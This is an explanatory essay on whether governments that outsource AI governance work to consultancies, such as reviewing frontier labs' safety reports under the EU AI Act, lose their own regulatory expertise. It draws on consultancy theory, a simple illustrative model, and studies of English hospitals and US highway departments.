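# Does Outsourcing AI Governance Expertise to Consultancies Weaken State Regulatory Capacity?

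## What is being outsourced, and what is regulatory capacity?

Outsourcing AI governance expertise means paying outside organisations to do part of a government's work in making and applying rules for AI, from advising on what a law should cover to testing individual models. Governments have bought advice from private firms for decades in areas such as health care, transport and tax, and scholars of public administration have long debated how this affects the civil service. Some argue that a state that buys its expertise gradually loses the ability to govern without the firms that supply it. Others, including the firms, respond that no state can employ people with every skill it needs. The disagreement is sharper over AI because few people outside frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, know how to assess those models.

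The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that spells out how to comply. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, a signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report covers the risks of large-scale harm that the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. The Office must then decide whether to accept the report as good enough evidence that the company has met its obligations. Its officials can do all of that work themselves or pay outsiders to do some of it.

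### Four categories of outside help

British officials use the word "consultant" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means any outsider on a government contract. The Cabinet Office, which sets UK policy on such contracts, distinguishes four categories. *Lessons learned* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists them together.

| Category | What the supplier provides | Time-limited? | Works inside the client's structure? | Business as usual? | At an AI regulator, for instance |
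|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Advice on options, or on carrying them out | Yes | No | No | A firm recommends how to organise the review of safety reports |
| Professional services | Services that are not mostly advice | Yes | No | Yes | A firm tests a new model and delivers a technical report |
| Managed services and business process outsourcing | Part or all of a continuing process | No | No | Yes | A firm runs the desk that receives incident reports |
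| Contingent labour | Contractors, agency workers and temporary staff | No | Yes | Yes | An agency engineer fills a vacant reviewer's post |

*The Consultancy Playbook* (2022), the Cabinet Office's guidance for government buyers, also distinguishes consultancies from contingent workers by responsibility. A consultancy is responsible for delivering a defined result, whereas the client manages contingent workers day to day and decides what they do.

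The line between consultancy and professional services matters a good deal for AI. The Cabinet Office drew it in the *Consultancy and professional services (C&PS) spend control*, an approval rule that lapsed in February 2023. Advice counted as professional services if it formed part of a formal report that the buyer needed for its ordinary business, such as a legal opinion or a technical report. By that test, a regulator that buys a technical report on every new AI model is buying professional services, and a count of its consultancy contracts would miss the purchase. The boundary is also a convention. The Scottish Government's *Procurement* guidance places consultancy within professional services, and the Cabinet Office said in July 2025 that it was revising its definitions.

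Contracts often cover more than one category, because buyers now tend to want one supplier for a whole project. A department may hire a firm to design, manage and deliver a digital programme, with advice, finished services and temporary staff all under one contract. The Home Office told the National Audit Office that its highest-value consultancy engagement was a £51 million mobile communications programme, which included services not traditionally considered consultancy. Suppliers also sell across these categories. Markson (2026), in *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm*, reported a £1.7 million contract for Guidehouse Europe, which advertises "advisory, technology, and managed services" together.

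Officials have some choice in how they label a mixed contract. Under the old approval rule, they sent such a contract through whichever control covered the largest share of the money. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has warned that loose definitions may let departments reclassify their spending instead of reducing it (Markson, 2026, *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*). The Cabinet Office has since asked the government's internal auditors to check whether 15 organisations follow the definitions (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*). National totals for consultancy spending are estimates until somebody settles how to classify it.

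### The four parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's ability to obtain information, understand it, decide on it independently and enforce the decision. It depends only partly on legal powers. In *Capacity in regulation*, Lodge and Mennicken (2017) point out that regulators with similar statutory powers have performed rather differently, and they draw attention to money, technical skill, staff numbers and access to information. They divide capacity into four kinds: analytical (diagnosing and forecasting developments), delivery (organising regulatory processes), oversight (monitoring and enforcement) and coordination (bringing scattered agencies and interested parties into a decision). Their scheme describes one organisation or several working together, while the definition above follows a single decision from beginning to end, which suits the case of the safety report.

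The lab wrote that report and chose what to put in it, so the AI Office has to be able to obtain more. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks the set of powers that includes this one among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. In practice much of the information will come through conversation, and officials who do not know what to ask will learn little from it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the preferred first tool, with the formal powers available where dialogue falls short.

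Understanding is harder to secure by law. Suppose the report states that the model gave no useful help with a dangerous biological task. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or given up too early. Telling these apart takes people with experience in AI evaluation (testing what a model can do or how it behaves). According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated text of that part of the Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and may request access to it, including its source code.

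To decide independently, officials must base their conclusions on the evidence, without deferring to the lab or to an adviser with a conflict of interest (a stake or duty that could bias the adviser's work). *The benefits of a distinct regulatory capability framework*, from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), lists managing conflicts and preventing capture among the skills a regulator needs, alongside data analysis and enforcement. Independence depends heavily on understanding, because officials who cannot follow the evidence have to trust somebody who can. If they trust the industry itself, they risk what von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, calls "informational capture".

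To enforce the rules, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials who use these powers against a large company will have to explain and defend their reasons. That is hard to do if they relied on a purchased assessment and nobody in the office can reconstruct how its author reached the conclusion.

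The AI Office has strong formal powers to obtain information and to enforce, but it has difficulty with the step in between, assessing the models. Christoph notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller. The Office therefore has an obvious reason to seek outside help.

### What a regulator can buy, and from whom

A state can outsource five kinds of AI governance work, which differ in how close they are to the decision on the safety report.

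Policy advice is the furthest away. It concerns what the law should do, such as whether labs must file reports at all or which models the duty should cover. It can also concern the regulators themselves. The UK's Office for AI commissioned The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study of whether British regulators saw a need to coordinate, share knowledge and pool resources on AI. Such pooling would be one alternative to each regulator buying expertise separately.

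Outsiders have already done important work in drafting rules. The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, according to the chairs' own statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The model report comes from that chapter, so outsiders led the work of deciding what a frontier lab has to tell the Commission.

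Technical evaluation and audit both involve checking the lab's claims, and people often confuse them. An evaluator tests the model, for example to see whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack. An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system or company against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. A lab's auditor might check whether staff ran the tests that the report describes, and whether senior managers saw the results before release. A model can do well in every test even if the company's procedures are badly disorganized, so a regulator may want both.

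The last task is the regulatory judgement itself, which is whether to accept the report, ask for more, or order the lab to act. EU law gives this decision to the Commission, and no official would openly put it out to tender. Officials can still give it away in practice by signing whatever conclusion the evaluator or auditor sends them. Whether they do depends on the regulator being an intelligent client, a buyer that knows enough to specify the work, judge its quality and reject it. The National Audit Office urges departments to strengthen that role in their ordinary consultancy contracts, where the work is usually easier to judge than an AI evaluation.

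The largest suppliers are the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which sell both audits and advice. Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group advise on policy and organisation, while technology consultancies such as Accenture also build and run systems. Specialist evaluators, both companies and non-profits, mainly test AI models. Other non-profits and universities supply research, drafting and individual experts.

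Political scientists usually distinguish non-profits and universities from consultancies. *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective*, by van den Berg, Howlett and colleagues, classifies consultants as "private sector insiders" who work close to decision-makers, and places academics and think tanks further away. The AI Office has blurred that distinction. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser and can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Commission rules provide for paying panel members for their tasks and require them to be independent of AI providers.

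Those safeguards address the risk that hired consultants have divided loyalties, but they do not settle whether the Office keeps the knowledge after the expert leaves. Non-profits can also have conflicts of interest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary AI developer, with sections on model reports and independent external assessors. If a lab adopted the template and a regulator then hired METR to assess the lab, METR would be assessing work based partly on its own advice.

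### Two rival answers

*The Big Con*, by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, makes the best-known case that outsourcing erodes the state's own abilities. It argues that officials learn a job by doing it, so when a firm does the job, the firm gains the experience instead. Inter Press Service's *Big Cons*, a sympathetic summary from 2023, quotes the central claim: "The more governments and businesses outsource, the less they know how to do." As officials lose confidence in their abilities, they hire consultants by default. Outsourcing also suits politicians who want someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions, which weakens accountability.

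The argument is quite strong when applied to the safety report. If an AI Office paid a firm to assess its first ten reports, it would have ten assessments but might employ nobody who had ever done one, so it might not notice if the eleventh were careless. The evidence in the summary is weaker than the argument. It consists largely of failures, including the UK's Test and Trace programme and McKinsey's part in France's vaccine rollout. These cases do not establish how often hiring consultants goes wrong, or whether the civil service was already weak when the consultants arrived.

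The opposing case is that governments need outsiders for some work. In *Governments want to cut wasteful spending on consultants. We agree*, Nous Group, a consultancy with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that a department cannot independently evaluate its own programme, would waste money employing a specialist it needed once every five years, and cannot sensibly keep enough permanent staff for every surge in work. Departments also told the National Audit Office that limits on pay and hiring make it hard to attract and keep skilled people.

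The argument can be made more strongly for AI than Nous Group makes it. Checking a claim about biological risk may take a microbiologist and several machine-learning engineers. If the regulator cannot recruit them and refuses to hire them on contract, it has to take the lab's word. Outsourcing then adds capacity that the state would otherwise lack, and some of it may remain through knowledge transfer, in which the hired firm passes skills to the public body's own staff during a contract. In the National Audit Office survey, 86% of respondents said that consultants made a valuable contribution, but only 48 people answered, and they worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so they were partly judging their own purchases.

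The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nous Group concedes that consultants are poor value as a permanent stopgap for "a sustained and predictable workload", and that governments which use them badly will erode their own capabilities. The Cabinet Office tells departments to exhaust internal options before hiring consultants and to ask whether the need for a skill is enduring. Much of the remaining disagreement is factual. Van den Berg and colleagues ask whether consultants replace permanent officials when a bureaucracy shrinks, which they call a "waterbed effect", or are added, much as permanent staff are, in areas where political priorities are shifting. The hollowing-out argument depends on replacement being common, but they found little quantitative data on the subject.

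By the test of enduring need, it seems a frontier AI regulator should employ its own assessors, because every major model comes with a new safety report. But one report may focus on cyberattacks and the next on biology, and a small office will struggle to keep good people in both fields.

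## How could hiring consultants weaken or build a state's own expertise?

The AI Office could employ cybersecurity specialists and hire a firm to assess the biology sections of the safety reports. Over several years, this could leave the Office's own staff knowing less or more. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for both outcomes, mostly from studies of management consultancy in hospitals, ministries and companies. These mechanisms should work in much the same way at an AI regulator, but their strength may differ because testing a model takes more technical skill than most management advice, and that skill goes out of date sooner.

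### How contracts could drain expertise

Mazzucato and Collington's case rests largely on the claim that officials who hand a task to a firm grow rusty at it and recruits never learn it. A contract takes practice away from officials only if they would otherwise have done the work themselves. To test the claim, a researcher could follow two groups of similar offices, one that outsourced a task and one that kept it, and later ask both to find errors planted in a sample report. If the offices that outsourced did just as well, the claim would be wrong. In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023) found no sign that English hospitals cut their management after spending more on consultants, but staff numbers are a much cruder measure than such a test, because managers can keep their jobs and still forget how to do the work.

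Consultancies may also hire specialists away from government. A firm that wins public contracts needs people who know the subject and the client, and it can often pay them more than a ministry can. The ministry, now short of experts, buys more from the firm. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes "revolving door" appointments at senior levels between consultancies and public bodies such as the NHS. Officials who come back from a consultancy may bring useful skills, though, so evidence of harm would be a net loss of specialists to consultancies that begins after the outsourcing does. In AI, the labs may compete harder for staff than consultancies do, in which case a regulator would lose many of the same people even if it never hired a consultant.

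Poor work is another danger, because much advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer finds hard to judge even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, seldom knows whether the old one would have lasted. If officials cannot tell careful advice from careless advice, a firm has less reason to take care, and the officials may base later decisions on its mistakes. Sturdy and colleagues see little evidence that clients systematically assess what consultants achieved for them. AI evaluations share some of this problem. Officials can rerun a test that a model failed, but if testers report that they found no dangerous ability, officials can only really check by searching again.

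Independent experts could test how well clients judge consultants' work by grading a sample of it without knowing which firms produced it, and comparing their grades with the clients' ratings. Close agreement would suggest that clients can judge quality. The National Audit Office's survey of buyers cannot establish whether they can.

Firms also have good reason to sell follow-on work. The University of Bristol policy briefing *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* reports that selling is "sovereign" in practice when consultancies promote staff, although they often claim to use balanced criteria. Studies cited by Sturdy and colleagues put repeat business at 50 to 70 per cent of consulting firms' projects. Long relationships can make a client more tolerant of mediocre work and a consultancy less inclined to try anything new.

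*In Search of Explanations for the Consulting Explosion*, by the German organisation scholars Ernst and Kieser (1999), examines why managers hire consultants so much. In Sturdy and colleagues' summary of its model, a manager faces a confusing situation and wants to feel in control of it. Consultants offer a ready-made solution, which eases the manager's anxiety. After they leave, new questions come up, and the manager hears that similar organisations have adopted a newer practice. The anxiety returns, so the manager hires consultants again. This cycle is one proposed cause of demand inflation, in which using consultants leads an organisation to use more of them later.

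Satisfied clients also return, so a high rate of repeat business is weak evidence for the cycle. Stronger evidence would be spending that rose after a first contract while the body's workload stayed the same, or later contracts that mostly addressed problems the consultants themselves had identified. Sturdy and colleagues found that English hospitals' past spending on consultants predicted their later spending. For an AI regulator, any rise in spending would also have to be compared with its workload, which will grow as labs release more models. Some clients hire consultants for reasons that have little to do with anxiety, such as getting a famous firm to lend authority to a decision they have already made. Officials learn nothing from such a contract, but it may not replace any in-house analysis either.

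Finally, a state can lose expertise when a contract ends. Consultants who test a model learn which approaches failed, which results looked odd and which of the lab's engineers gave useful answers. Little of this reaches the final report, and the rest leaves with them. Stakeholders told the National Audit Office that officials often put off learning until the end of a project, when everyone has turned to the next problem, and then shorten it or skip it. Staff turnover, vague contracts and firms' wish to protect their intellectual property add to the loss. Asking officials to update the work a year later without the firm's help would directly test what they had learned. Buying the same work repeatedly would be a warning sign, but the National Audit Office found the data too inconsistent for departments to see which skills gaps they keep paying consultants to fill.

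### How contracts could build it

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives three reasons to use consultants: to get specialist expertise, to add staff time and to seek a second opinion.

Hiring outside specialists makes the most sense when a regulator needs a rare skill only briefly. A regulator that needs a virologist for three weeks a year cannot keep one busy, and a virologist with nothing to do will lose touch with the field or resign. A virologist hired as a consultant spends the rest of the year in a laboratory and stays up to date. Contract records would show whether a regulator's need is only occasional. If it buys the same skill every quarter, it should probably employ someone who has it.

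Consultants can also help by adding staff time. Suppose three labs file safety reports in the same month. Contractors could do the routine checking, freeing permanent staff to work through the difficult parts and learn from them. A manager under pressure might instead give the hard technical questions to the contractors and the paperwork to the officials. Work logs would record who did which tasks, and if the need was temporary, spending should fall again after the peak. Consultants and departments both told the National Audit Office that consultants add less value when they serve only as temporary workers in busy periods.

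The third reason, an outside view, has some support even from a sceptical reading of the industry's own arguments. In *Transaction Cost Theory and Management Consulting*, Canbäck (1998) examined six reasons for hiring consultants put forward by Marvin Bower, who led McKinsey for decades, and found only one plainly correct, which was that consultants have varied experience outside the client. A firm that has tested models for several governments may recognise a flaw that officials in any one of them would miss. But outsiders do not always know more. When the Cabinet Office hired McKinsey to work on civil service reform, the Institute for Government objected that government ought to know more about past reforms than outsiders do. Comparing the consultants' recommendations with what the staff had already proposed is a fair test of whether the client paid for more than reassurance.

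All three kinds of help leave the state with more expertise if officials work alongside the consultants. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, did this when it set up the Building Safety Regulator. The Executive lacked the staff and skills to do this alone, so it brought a consultancy fully into the programme team, including at the level where managers made decisions. It told the National Audit Office that the arrangement was a great success and that the firm did more than its contract required.

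This case is encouraging for AI because it also involves a new safety regulator in a technical field. But the evidence is the client's assessment of its own project, and it covers how well the firm worked, not what officials could do after the firm left. The National Audit Office also heard of "blended" teams in which officials and consultants had separate leaders, processes and technology. To confirm that a blended team built expertise, someone would have to check whether officials can now do tasks they could not do before.

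### When buying beats making

Economists have a general theory of when an organisation should buy a service and when it should do the work itself. Ronald Coase began it in 1937 by asking why firms exist, given that people could arrange production through contracts, and why one giant firm does not produce everything. His answer was that both arrangements have costs. A buyer must find out the price, negotiate a contract and deal with the consequences if the contract was based on bad information. An employer must administer its staff, will sometimes assign them to the wrong work, and may find them less motivated as the organisation grows. These transaction costs come on top of the cost of producing the service, and Canbäck stresses that a sensible buyer compares the total of the two under each option. A specialist firm may do a job so much more cheaply than the client that it is worth hiring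 even if the contract is troublesome.

Oliver Williamson later developed the theory by assuming that people cannot foresee everything, so every contract has gaps, and that some people will exploit those gaps. Three conditions then favour doing work in-house. The first is asset specificity, which means that the work depends on skills or equipment with little value outside that one relationship. Either side may then be able to demand better terms by threatening to leave. The second is uncertainty, because nobody can write a contract that covers every possible outcome. The third is frequency, because negotiating repeatedly costs more than employing someone.

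Canbäck describes how the owners of early New England factories supplied the machinery and hired contractors to run production inside the factory. The contractors understood the operations better than the owners did, raised productivity by more than the owners expected, and kept the gains. By the end of the nineteenth century, firms that managed production themselves had replaced this system.

Canbäck argues that most problems in ordinary consultancy are one-offs, and that the main question is how specific the consultant's knowledge is to one client. Those criteria strengthen the case for reviewing safety reports in-house. Reports arrive steadily, the technology can change during a single contract, and a reviewer who remembers a lab's previous reports has knowledge worth far more to the regulator than to most other employers. A specialised biology test is closer to the typical consultancy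 job, because the need is occasional and many clients can use the same skill.

The theory is limited as a guide for public bodies because it assumes that clients can compare costs. Sturdy and colleagues object that buyers of a credence good rarely have the information to do so, or look for it. The practice that a client's own staff lose is especially easy to overlook, because it is not included in the contract price and a different manager may have to deal with the consequences several years later.

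### Weak bodies may hire more because they are weak

A strong correlation between heavy use of consultants and poor in-house expertise would not establish that the consultants caused the damage, because governments that already lack expertise may hire more consultants. *The Siren Call to Reduce Reliance on Consultants* (Beaton-Wells, 2024) argues that this happened. Governments, on this account, spent decades stripping the public service of core skills such as policy evaluation and data analysis, and consultants then became the "band aid solution". British departments told the National Audit Office about limits on pay and hiring that fit this account, since in some cases departments filled the resulting gaps with consultants.

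Both accounts may be true of the same ministry, which could hire consultants because it is weak and become weaker by relying on them. Researchers can make some progress by checking whether expertise declined before or after the spending rose. They can learn more from an event that changed the use of consultants for reasons unrelated to a body's weakness, such as a government-wide cap on contracts. If the bodies that had relied most on consultants then rebuilt their skills by doing the work themselves, the consultants had probably been keeping them from developing those skills. If they left the work undone, the shortage of skills had another cause.

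### A small model

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let K be the expertise of a public body, and suppose that it changes from one year to the next like this:

K next year = (1 − d)K + W[a(1 − s) + bs]

The body loses a share d of its expertise each year as people leave and knowledge goes out of date. It has an amount W of work each year and sends a share s of that work to outside firms. Staff learn an amount a from each unit of work they do themselves and an amount b from each unit that a firm does for them. Expertise settles at W[a(1 − s) + bs]/d, the level at which yearly losses equal yearly learning.

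Suppose W is 100, a is 0.5, b is 0.1 and d is 0.2. A body that does all its own work learns 50 units a year and settles at 250 units. If it outsources 60% of the work, it learns 20 units a year from the work it keeps and 6 from the work it buys, so it settles at 130 units. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Case | Learning per year | Yearly loss (d) | Long-run expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
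| All work in-house | 50 | 0.2 | 250 |
| 60% outsourced, staff learn little from firms (b = 0.1) | 26 | 0.2 | 130 |
| 60% outsourced, staff learn as much as from their own work (b = 0.5) | 50 | 0.2 | 250 |
| All work in-house, knowledge dates faster | 50 | 0.4 | 125 |
| 60% outsourced, b = 0.1, knowledge dates faster | 26 | 0.4 | 65 |

If b equals a, outsourcing doesn't reduce the body's expertise, however much of the work it gives away. Doubling d halves both long-run levels and makes the loss happen sooner. With d at 0.2, a body that starts at 250 and begins outsourcing 60% of its work drops to 226 after a year and takes about three years to fall halfway to its new level of 130. With d at 0.4, a body that starts at 125 drops to 101 after a year and falls halfway to its new level of 65 in less than a year and a half. AI is changing quickly, so an AI regulator probably has a high d and less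 time to notice a mistake.

Those figures assume that officials would have done all 100 units themselves. If a hiring freeze instead limits them to 40 units with or without consultants, the other 60 go undone unless consultants do them. Expertise then settles at 100 without consultants and 130 with them. Critics can therefore count the same contract as a loss of 120, and its defenders as a gain of 30, depending on what they think would have happened otherwise. At these values of a and b, outsourcing reduces expertise only if officials would have done more than a fifth of the outsourced work themselves. The dispute therefore depends on how much staff learn from the firm and whether anyone in-house would have done the work, neither of which is recorded in a contract register.

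The model can also represent the other mechanisms. If consultancies poach staff, d rises. An increase from 0.2 to 0.25 would lower the long-run level with 60% outsourced from 130 to 104, and poaching would do some harm even if b equalled a. Demand inflation raises s gradually, while under reverse causation a body with a low K chooses a high s. The model's most serious simplification is probably that it keeps b fixed. Officials who already know a subject are likely to learn more from watching an expert than beginners are, so weak bodies, which most need the contracts, may learn the least from them.

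### What the client must be able to do, and what the contract can require

The idea of the intelligent client is well developed in industries where bad work can kill people. HSE's *Intelligent customer capability* links it to "corporate memory", which suffers when experienced staff leave. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects companies that run nuclear sites to have enough of this capability to write all work specifications and to review finished work before accepting it. The practitioners' website Human Factors 101 warns that a company that loses this capability may no longer understand its own safety case, the documented argument that the site is safe.

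Although these British rules apply to the operators of dangerous sites and the client here is the regulator, buying technical work is much the same for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), since superseded, was written for nuclear regulators. It covers how they should decide whether they need outside experts and how they should choose them.

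An AI regulator would first have to recognise that it needs help, then write a specification setting out which dangerous abilities the firm should look for and how hard it must try before reporting that the model lacks them. During the work, officials would need to notice if the testers were prompting the model badly. At the end, they would have to be able to reject the result and explain why. ONR allows contractors to perform the intelligent customer role if they have completed the site's own training and work under its procedures. That may solve a shortage for a while, but when the contractors left, a regulator that relied on them would lose its judgement as well as its technical help.

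An intelligent client can also use the contract to raise b. The Australian Department of Finance's *Knowledge Transfer* provides a model clause that requires the supplier to carry out agreed activities, such as running workshops, writing user guides and answering officials' questions. The supplier must ensure that these activities enable staff to understand the processes involved and build skills in the subject. The Department advises agencies to spread the activities over the whole contract, attach milestones to them and consider pricing them separately. With a separate price, an agency can withhold payment for the training if it never takes place. The National Audit Office reports that Australia and France require knowledge-transfer clauses in all engagements with consultants, but Australia's model clause is marked "Optional", and its notes recommend it only for contracts where retaining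 the knowledge matters.

In Britain, the Government Consulting Hub's *Knowledge and Skills* (2022) made knowledge transfer the default for every consultancy assignment. It recommended shadowing, coaching and mixed teams, and asked departments to set aside staff time for them. It also suggested measuring success by counting the tasks that officials could now complete or the problems they could now solve. The government closed the Hub in January 2023, months after it issued this advice, and discontinued the online platform on which departments were supposed to share what they had learned. The National Audit Office now urges departments to specify in each contract which skills they want to develop and how the firm will pass them on, and not to rely solely on a handover of documents at the end. In France, the Prime Minister's office has since 2022 required officials to join consultants' teams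 as far as possible.

If the model's numbers were right, raising b from 0.1 to 0.3 would lift long-run expertise from 130 to 190 and halve the loss. A contract clause alone is unlikely to achieve that. An office without a biologist has nobody suitable to shadow the firm's biologist, and a firm that teaches its client thoroughly may lose the next contract. The University of Bristol briefing proposes procurement rules that limit repeat business. These would reduce firms' incentive to withhold knowledge, but they could also force a regulator to drop the only good evaluator it can find. A contract could also make part of the fee depend on officials carrying out the next evaluation themselves while the firm watches and corrects them.

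## What do statistical studies of consultant use find?

Little data exists for testing these mechanisms statistically. The British government records what it spends on consultants but not how it uses them, according to the National Audit Office's *Governments use of external consultants* (2025), and private companies rarely disclose which consultants they hire. The most useful statistics come from English hospitals, American highway departments and Belgian companies, where records are unusually good.

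### Repeat spending in English hospitals

NHS trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, report their consultancy spending in their annual accounts. Sturdy and colleagues combined these accounts with official data on costs and activity for acute hospital trusts from 2009/10 to 2012/13. This gave them 495 observations, each covering one trust in one year, from about three-quarters of England's acute trusts. Trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants, but the median was £844,000 because some trusts spent heavily. This spending covers advice on strategy, structure, management and operations, which is quite different work from testing an AI model.

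A trust's spending in one year predicted its spending in the next, with a coefficient of 0.59 after allowing for its size, location, teaching status and several other characteristics. If one trust spends £1 million more than an otherwise similar trust this year, the model predicts that it will spend £590,000 more next year. Sturdy and colleagues interpret this as demand inflation.

The coefficient doesn't support that strong a reading. The predicted gap between those trusts is about £350,000 after two years and about £205,000 after three. If hiring consultants led trusts to spend more and more on them, the gap should widen, which would require a coefficient above one. A coefficient below one means the gap persists but shrinks. This could reflect a milder kind of demand inflation, in which a contract raises later spending by an amount that fades over time, but only if the earlier spending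 caused the later spending.

Total NHS spending on consultants grew from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014. The regression cannot explain that growth because it adjusts separately for each year, which removes any rise that all trusts shared.

Lasting differences between trusts could also produce the persistence. Suppose each trust has its own normal level of spending, perhaps because its board likes outside advice or it has a long building programme, and its actual spending varies randomly around that level. One year's spending then has no effect on the next, but trusts with a high normal level still tend to spend heavily in both years, so the regression produces a positive coefficient. In this simple case, the coefficient equals the share of the variation in spending that comes from lasting differences. If those differences made up 59% of the variation left after the controls,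 the coefficient would be 0.59 even without demand inflation.

The usual remedy is to compare each trust only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. Sturdy and colleagues did not use it in this regression, which was reasonable because the method tends to understate persistence with only four years of data. A longer run of accounts would help to separate the two explanations.

### Did consultants make hospitals less efficient?

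Sturdy and colleagues measured efficiency by the Reference Cost Index, which compares a trust's costs with the sector average, and by total spending per bed. Trusts that spent more on consultants had higher costs on both measures.

Total spending includes the consultants' fees, so part of the second result is automatic. The average trust in the sample had 734 beds, so £1 million in fees would add about £1,400 to its spending per bed. The regression implies a rise of about £12,400, and the fees account for only about a ninth of that.

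That conversion assumes that the regression measures consultancy in thousands of pounds, as the paper's table of averages does. The assumption is uncertain because the paper also mentions rescaling the main variables, but it roughly fits the researchers' worked example. They estimate that, among trusts that outsourced heavily and relied on certain kinds of private finance, £550,000 of consultancy went with a 1% rise in the cost index and a 2% rise in spending per bed. The average trust spent about £290 million a year in total, so 1% to 2% is roughly £3 million to £6 million.

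The public heard a much lower figure. University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*, a briefing on an earlier paper by the same team, covers the same four years and puts the average loss at £10,600 per trust per year, on top of the fees. The later paper's estimate is hundreds of times larger. It is for heavy outsourcers rather than the average trust, but that can't explain most of the gap. The briefing does not explain how the team calculated its figure. One possibility is that the team reported a per-bed figure as a per-trust one. The later paper's coefficient implies a rise of about £15,000 per *bed* at the average level of consultancy spending, so £10,600 per bed would be believable.

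The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* repeats the £10,600 loss alongside a fall in efficiency of 3.5% to 8%. The percentages come from comparing low and high levels of consultancy spending, and 3.5% of an average trust's budget is about £10 million. These numbers have not been reconciled, so none of them can yet be reliably quoted as the cost of hiring consultants.

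The larger estimates are also doubtful evidence of cause and effect. They imply that each £1 spent on consultancy was associated with about £9 of extra cost, including the fee. Bad advice could add that much cost, for example through a botched reorganisation, but the same pattern would appear if trusts with expensive problems hired more consultants to deal with them.

Sturdy and colleagues checked the direction of causation in two ways, but did not report the figures for either. They first replaced each year's consultancy spending with the previous year's and got similar results. This adds little, because spending is so persistent that last year's figure partly stands in for this year's. They then tested whether inefficient trusts went on to spend more on consultants and found no statistically significant link. This is better evidence against reverse causation, but a sample of this size could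 miss a modest effect. Neither check rules out a third factor, such as a financial crisis or a new building, that both raises costs and brings in consultants.

The researchers concede that their results are "not absolute proof of causality". The earlier briefing made a stronger claim, that further analysis suggested "it is the intervention of management consultants that causes inefficiency". But it also reported that, among the quarter of trusts that used consultants most, a third became moderately more efficient. The team also found no significant effect of consultancy spending on patients' ratings of their experience.

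### Hospitals with more managers hired more consultants

University of Bristol researchers found that trusts with more managers used more external consultants, which they describe as surprising. This is the opposite of what we would expect if consultants filled the gaps left by a shrinking staff. The pattern was weaker in trusts that had internal consultants, specialists on the payroll who do similar work.

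This counts against the simple version of hollowing-out, as does Kirkpatrick and colleagues' finding that hospitals did not cut their management after spending more on consultants. One likely reason is that managers commission consultants, and a trust with more managers has more projects under way and more people with a budget to spend. If so, an AI regulator could double its staff and end up spending more on consultants. Hiring specialists who can do the consultants' work might be more effective, though trusts that employ internal consultants may differ from other trusts in many ways.

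A trust can also keep its managers but outsource other work. Sturdy and colleagues found that an extra £1 million of consultancy spending was associated with about 1.3 percentage points more outsourcing of non-clinical services such as cleaning and maintenance. Some of those trusts may have already decided to outsource and hired consultants to arrange it, so this too is weak evidence that the advice caused the change.

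### Roads and the people who buy them

American state highway departments resemble an AI regulator in one useful respect, which is that their engineers act as intelligent clients. They specify the work, choose a contractor and inspect the result, but seldom build roads themselves. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) gathered the costs of 250 similar resurfacing projects, five from each state, and surveyed 123 highway officials and 211 road contractors. The projects cost an average of $368,000 per lane-mile (one lane of road a mile long).

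Roads cost more in states where respondents believed that consultants raised costs. An increase of one standard deviation in that belief (roughly a typical state's distance from the average) was associated with a 19% higher cost per lane-mile, or about $70,000. These costs include only what each state paid the road builder, so the consultants' own fees cannot explain the difference. Officials and contractors suggested that consultants who do not know the department well draw up vague plans, so builders raise their bids to cover the risk and the state has to renegotiate when the plans turn out to be wrong.

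This measure is based on opinion. Respondents rated how the department's use of consultants affected costs, on a five-point scale from a large reduction to a large increase. High road costs in a state may lead people who work there to blame consultants. Respondents also reported how often the department used consultants to draw up project plans. Those answers are closer to a measure of actual use, and they had no clear relationship with cost.

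| Measure, raised by one standard deviation | Difference in cost per lane-mile | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that consultants raise costs | 19% higher | Holds after correction for multiple tests |
| How often consultants draw up plans | 8% higher | Could easily be chance |
| Highway employees per resident | 16% lower | Weak |
| Belief that the department has enough staff | 5% higher | Could easily be chance |
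| Rating of the quality of department staff | 14% lower | Does not hold after correction |

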